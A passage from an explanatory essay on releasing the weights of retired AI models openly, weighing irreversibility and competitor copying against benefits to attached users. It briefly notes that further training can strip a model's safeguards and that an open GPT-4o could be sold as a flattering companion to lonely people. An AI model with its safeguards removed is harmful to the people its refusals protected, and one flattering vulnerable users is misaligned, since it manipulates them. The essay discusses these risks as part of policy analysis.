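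The main objection to releasing the weights is that nobody can take them back. If someone discovered a dangerous ability a year later, the developer could neither suspend the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, nor add a filter that users couldn't remove. Users could weaken the model's safeguards by training it further, as Kaplan's experiments on two small models suggest. Developers also worry that competitors could copy the model or learn from it how the company builds its newer ones.

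Deciding whether to release a retired model openly can be hard even when the danger doesn't involve weapons. Openly releasing GPT-4o would give its supporters what they asked for, including the version that OpenAI never offered as a dated snapshot. It would also let anyone use the model to sell a flattering companion to lonely people, without the routing that OpenAI had added for emotional conversations.

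Releasing models according to their relative risk would be better than releasing every model on retirement. A developer could publish a model once openly available ones are at least as capable and outside testers have found no serious danger particular to it. The release would then greatly benefit people attached to the model and be of little use to malicious users. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 would be good candidates. If a model were retired after only a year, users might have to wait several more years for its release, so the owner of a persistent agent would still need another model in the meantime.
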